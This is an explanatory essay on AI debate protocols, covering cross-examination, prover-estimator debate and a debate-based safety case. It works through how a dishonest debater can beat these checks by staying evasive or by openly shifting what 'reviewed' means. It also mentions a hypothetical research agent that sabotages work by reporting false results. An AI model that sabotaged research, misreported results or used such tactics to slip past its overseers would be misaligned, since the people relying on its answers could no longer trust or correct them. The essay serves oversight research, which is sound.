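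When a term is vague, an honest debater will be unsure whether it applies in borderline cases. If ten copies of that debater are asked about the same borderline case, some will probably say yes and others no, so a fair cross-examiner has to ask about clear cases.

Another reader pointed out that the absent teammate could predict how the debate would go and give an answer that fits. A saved copy of an AI system could do the same, and the bank could easily guess that the honest debater would attack the step from opening a log to reading it. Predicting the debate would be harder if chance helped decide where it went next. Barnes and Christiano mention one such rule, in which each debater proposes a subclaim and the system picks one at random.

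The researchers themselves worried that a debater might be evasive throughout, never saying anything specific enough to refute or contradict. They hoped that the debater would eventually need a specific claim to advance the argument, but they didn't rule out a strategy that mixed evasion with inconsistency.

The researchers were also unsure that training would work. Cross-examination rewards a debater for being unpredictable to one copy of itself while coordinating with others. They compared this to rock-paper-scissors between teams of two and thought that the game had no equilibrium, meaning no set of strategies that all the players would want to keep. Training might then cycle between strategies instead of settling on honest answers. They reported that the method seemed promising in several practical examples, but those examples are not a test against a determined opponent.

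### When the debater admits every shift

Suppose the bank's first round contains nodes 1, 4 and 7, all worded "our payments are reviewed". The honest debater picks a payment that nobody read, although staff opened the log that week. It asks several saved copies whether "reviewed" covers this payment at each of the three nodes.

| What the copies answer | What the honest debater can do |
|---|---|
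| Yes at all three nodes | Dispute the step from "reviewed" to a person's approval |
| No at all three nodes | Dispute node 1, because the bank has shown only that a log exists |
| Yes at node 1 and no at node 7 | Dispute the half in which the answer changes |
| Different copies give different answers | Quote the contradiction |

A bank that wants to hide the shift has no good answer to the outsider's question. It also can't redefine the question if the debate has what Barnes and Christiano call a question-definer. In their physics debates, this person explained what the original question meant without seeing the debate or the correct answer. They could confirm that an unread payment doesn't have anyone's approval.

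But the bank can admit the shift openly. It can say that an unread payment counts at node 2 but not at node 3, and that the difference is negligible because people who open a log nearly always read it. Every copy will give the same answer. Cross-examination then produces a complete and honest record of what the term means at each node, and a judge who thinks each shift is small enough still approves the argument.

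Another rule from Barnes and Christiano seems to help by letting the honest debater dispute whether the claims in a round, taken together, support the answer. In the first round, the debater could attack the whole jump from a log to an approval. But the next round would then be about that jump, and the bank could defend it by breaking it into smaller steps.

The judge therefore needs a rule for adding the shifts up. For some arguments she could count the cases that drop out along the way. Suppose the bank claims only that a person approves at least 95% of payments in time. All of its 1,000 payments are in the log. If *L*ₖ is the number of payments that count as "reviewed" before shift *k* but not after it, then

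payments approved in time ≥ 1,000 − (*L*₁ + *L*₂ + … + *L*ₙ)

The bank's conclusion follows if the losses add up to no more than 50. Suppose a person really approves only 40 payments, and the bank spreads the loss of the other 960 evenly over sixty shifts. Each shift loses 16 payments, or 1.6% of the total. A judge who allows each shift to lose 5% will accept all sixty, but one who allows 5% for the whole argument will reject the fourth shift, which brings the losses to 64.

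This rule also works with recursion, for the same reason as in the prime-counting example. The bank has to divide its allowance of 50 between the two halves of the argument. The true losses total 960, so at least one half must lose more than its share, and the honest debater picks that half. After about six rounds, they reach a single shift. If the bank has divided its allowance evenly, it now claims that this shift loses less than one payment. The shift actually loses 16 payments, and the honest debater can name them.

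If the conclusion is about all payments, as in the original example, the allowance is zero, so a single lost payment exceeds it. The rule is harder to apply to terms such as "fair" or "secure", because it needs cases that somebody can count.

### Probabilities instead of a single target

The rules so far require the honest debater to choose one node to attack. The prover-estimator debate of Brown-Cohen and colleagues removes this requirement. They designed it for obfuscated arguments, in which neither debater can find the flaw.

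The prover, Alice, answers a question and breaks her argument into subclaims. The estimator, Bob, gives a probability for her answer and then for the subclaims. He can also say how the subclaims depend on each other, for example that one of two is false but he doesn't know which. Alice picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong, says whether it is too high or too low, and breaks that subclaim into further subclaims.

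In each new round, Bob's old probability for a claim is compared with the one his new probabilities imply. If the two differ and Alice predicted the direction of the error, she gains a reward and Bob loses the same amount. In the last round, a human judge rules on the claim itself. If Alice has the direction of Bob's error right, she gains a reward proportional to the error, and Bob again loses the same amount.

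Alice can't exploit a flaw that she can't find. Suppose she offers ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Alice will probably pick a true one, so his error is only 10 percentage points. If she does the same in the next round, his error shrinks to about 1 point.

Bob's freedom to spread small doubts could also sink a good argument, which is why the method needs stability. Suppose each subclaim has a chance of at most ε of being wrong, and the errors are arranged as harmfully as possible. An argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε,

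probability that the result is wrong ≤ ρ × ε

If two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, a quarter of those supporting studies would have to be wrong to eliminate the majority. Suppose that a quarter of them, picked at random each time, are wrong. Each supporting study then has only a one in four chance of being wrong, but the majority is always lost, so ρ is 4. If an argument needs all of its 99 subclaims, a single error makes it fail. Suppose that exactly one subclaim, picked at random each time, is wrong. Each subclaim then has only a 1 in 99 chance of being wrong, but the argument always fails, so ρ is 99.

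Without stability, an honest prover may lose with a correct argument, because Bob's doubts about her subclaims can outweigh it. An honest estimator can still defeat a false argument, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that their method needs stability to be useful but not to be safe. The July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint. The preprint defined stability through conditional probabilities, while the new version uses the overall probability that each subclaim is wrong.

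### Can small doubts express drift?

Suppose the bank's argument has 64 shifts, and Alice halves it six times. Bob thinks there is a 64% chance that the argument fails. He gives each half a 32% chance of failing, each quarter 16%, and so on down to 1% for a single shift. His numbers are consistent from round to round if he adds that no two shifts fail together. An honest critic of drift would say the same thing, that every shift is nearly acceptable but the argument as a whole probably isn't.

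But the judge has the last word, and if she accepts the shift in front of her, the rules count Bob's 1% as an error. The rewards show what this does to him. Each half of the argument is needed, so ρ is 2, and the protocol then doubles the size of the available rewards each round. Alice first gets 1/128 multiplied by the probability that Bob gave her answer. In the last round she gets the size of his error. If his doubt about the whole argument is *u*, her total is on average

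(1 − *u*)/128 + *u*/64 = (1 + *u*)/128

The more Bob doubts, the greater her reward. He does best with *u* = 0, so training would teach him to accept the bank's argument.

Bob would do better if judges sometimes rejected a shift in meaning. If one judge in a hundred rejected each shift, his 1% would be exactly right, and Alice would earn nothing in the last round. But an honest argument would be doubted just as much if its wording bothered one judge in a hundred at every step. The proof doesn't cover this case, because it treats human judgment as a fixed function that always gives the same answer to the same question.

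Bob also needs to know what a claim means before he can give it a probability. Suppose Alice claims that "our payments are reviewed", and Bob takes this to mean that a person approves them and gives it 5%. In the next round, she supports the claim by saying that the software keeps a log and that staff can open it. He gives both statements nearly 100%. If "reviewed" now means only this, his earlier estimate looks about 95 points too low, and Alice is rewarded for predicting that, even though his estimates were about different claims and both were right.

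The protocol has one safeguard that resembles a saved copy. In the last round, it takes Alice's answers about the basic facts from a version of her that hasn't seen the debate, so those answers have to be consistent with each other whichever path the debate took. But the two sides of the bank's debate already agree on those facts and differ over what "reviewed" means further up the argument tree.

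Asking Bob to look at all the shifts side by side isn't practical either. In the proof, the bound on his computation grows about eightfold with each subclaim added to a round, so each round can contain only a few.

### A known gap in the case for debate

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works in an offline data centre that the company resets between tasks. The main danger is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by reporting false results. The company trains the agent through prover-estimator debate and keeps training it while it is in use.

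The sketch has to show that the agent has learned to debate well and that debating well means giving correct answers most of the time. It also has to show that the error rate stays low in use and that the remaining errors are too few to cause unacceptable harm. Buhl and colleagues say that current techniques don't yet support a strong argument of this kind.

The argument that good debating leads to correct answers uses an imaginary process that is far too large to run. This process produces every possible argument and counterargument, and simulated human judges rule at the end of every branch. A debate is supposed to reach the same result while following only one branch.

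Buhl and colleagues point out that even this complete process might accept a false conclusion. A debater could define the same term differently in different subclaims, producing an argument that looks valid but isn't. Judges who see only the ends of the branches may never notice the inconsistency.

They think cross-examination avoids this failure but prover-estimator debate doesn't, and they list combining the two as an open problem. Their view of cross-examination seems too hopeful for meaning drift. Cross-examination penalizes a debater for being inconsistent about what a claim means, but a bank that openly gives "reviewed" seven definitions is consistent.

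A combined protocol might let Bob question a saved copy of Alice about a few test cases before he gives any probabilities. His probabilities would then apply to claims whose meanings he knew. But the proof for prover-estimator debate covers a game in which Alice chooses a strategy and Bob responds using only slightly more computation than she does. Cross-examination would change that game, and the OpenAI researchers suspected that their version of cross-examination had no equilibrium. Someone would have to prove the guarantee again for the new rules.
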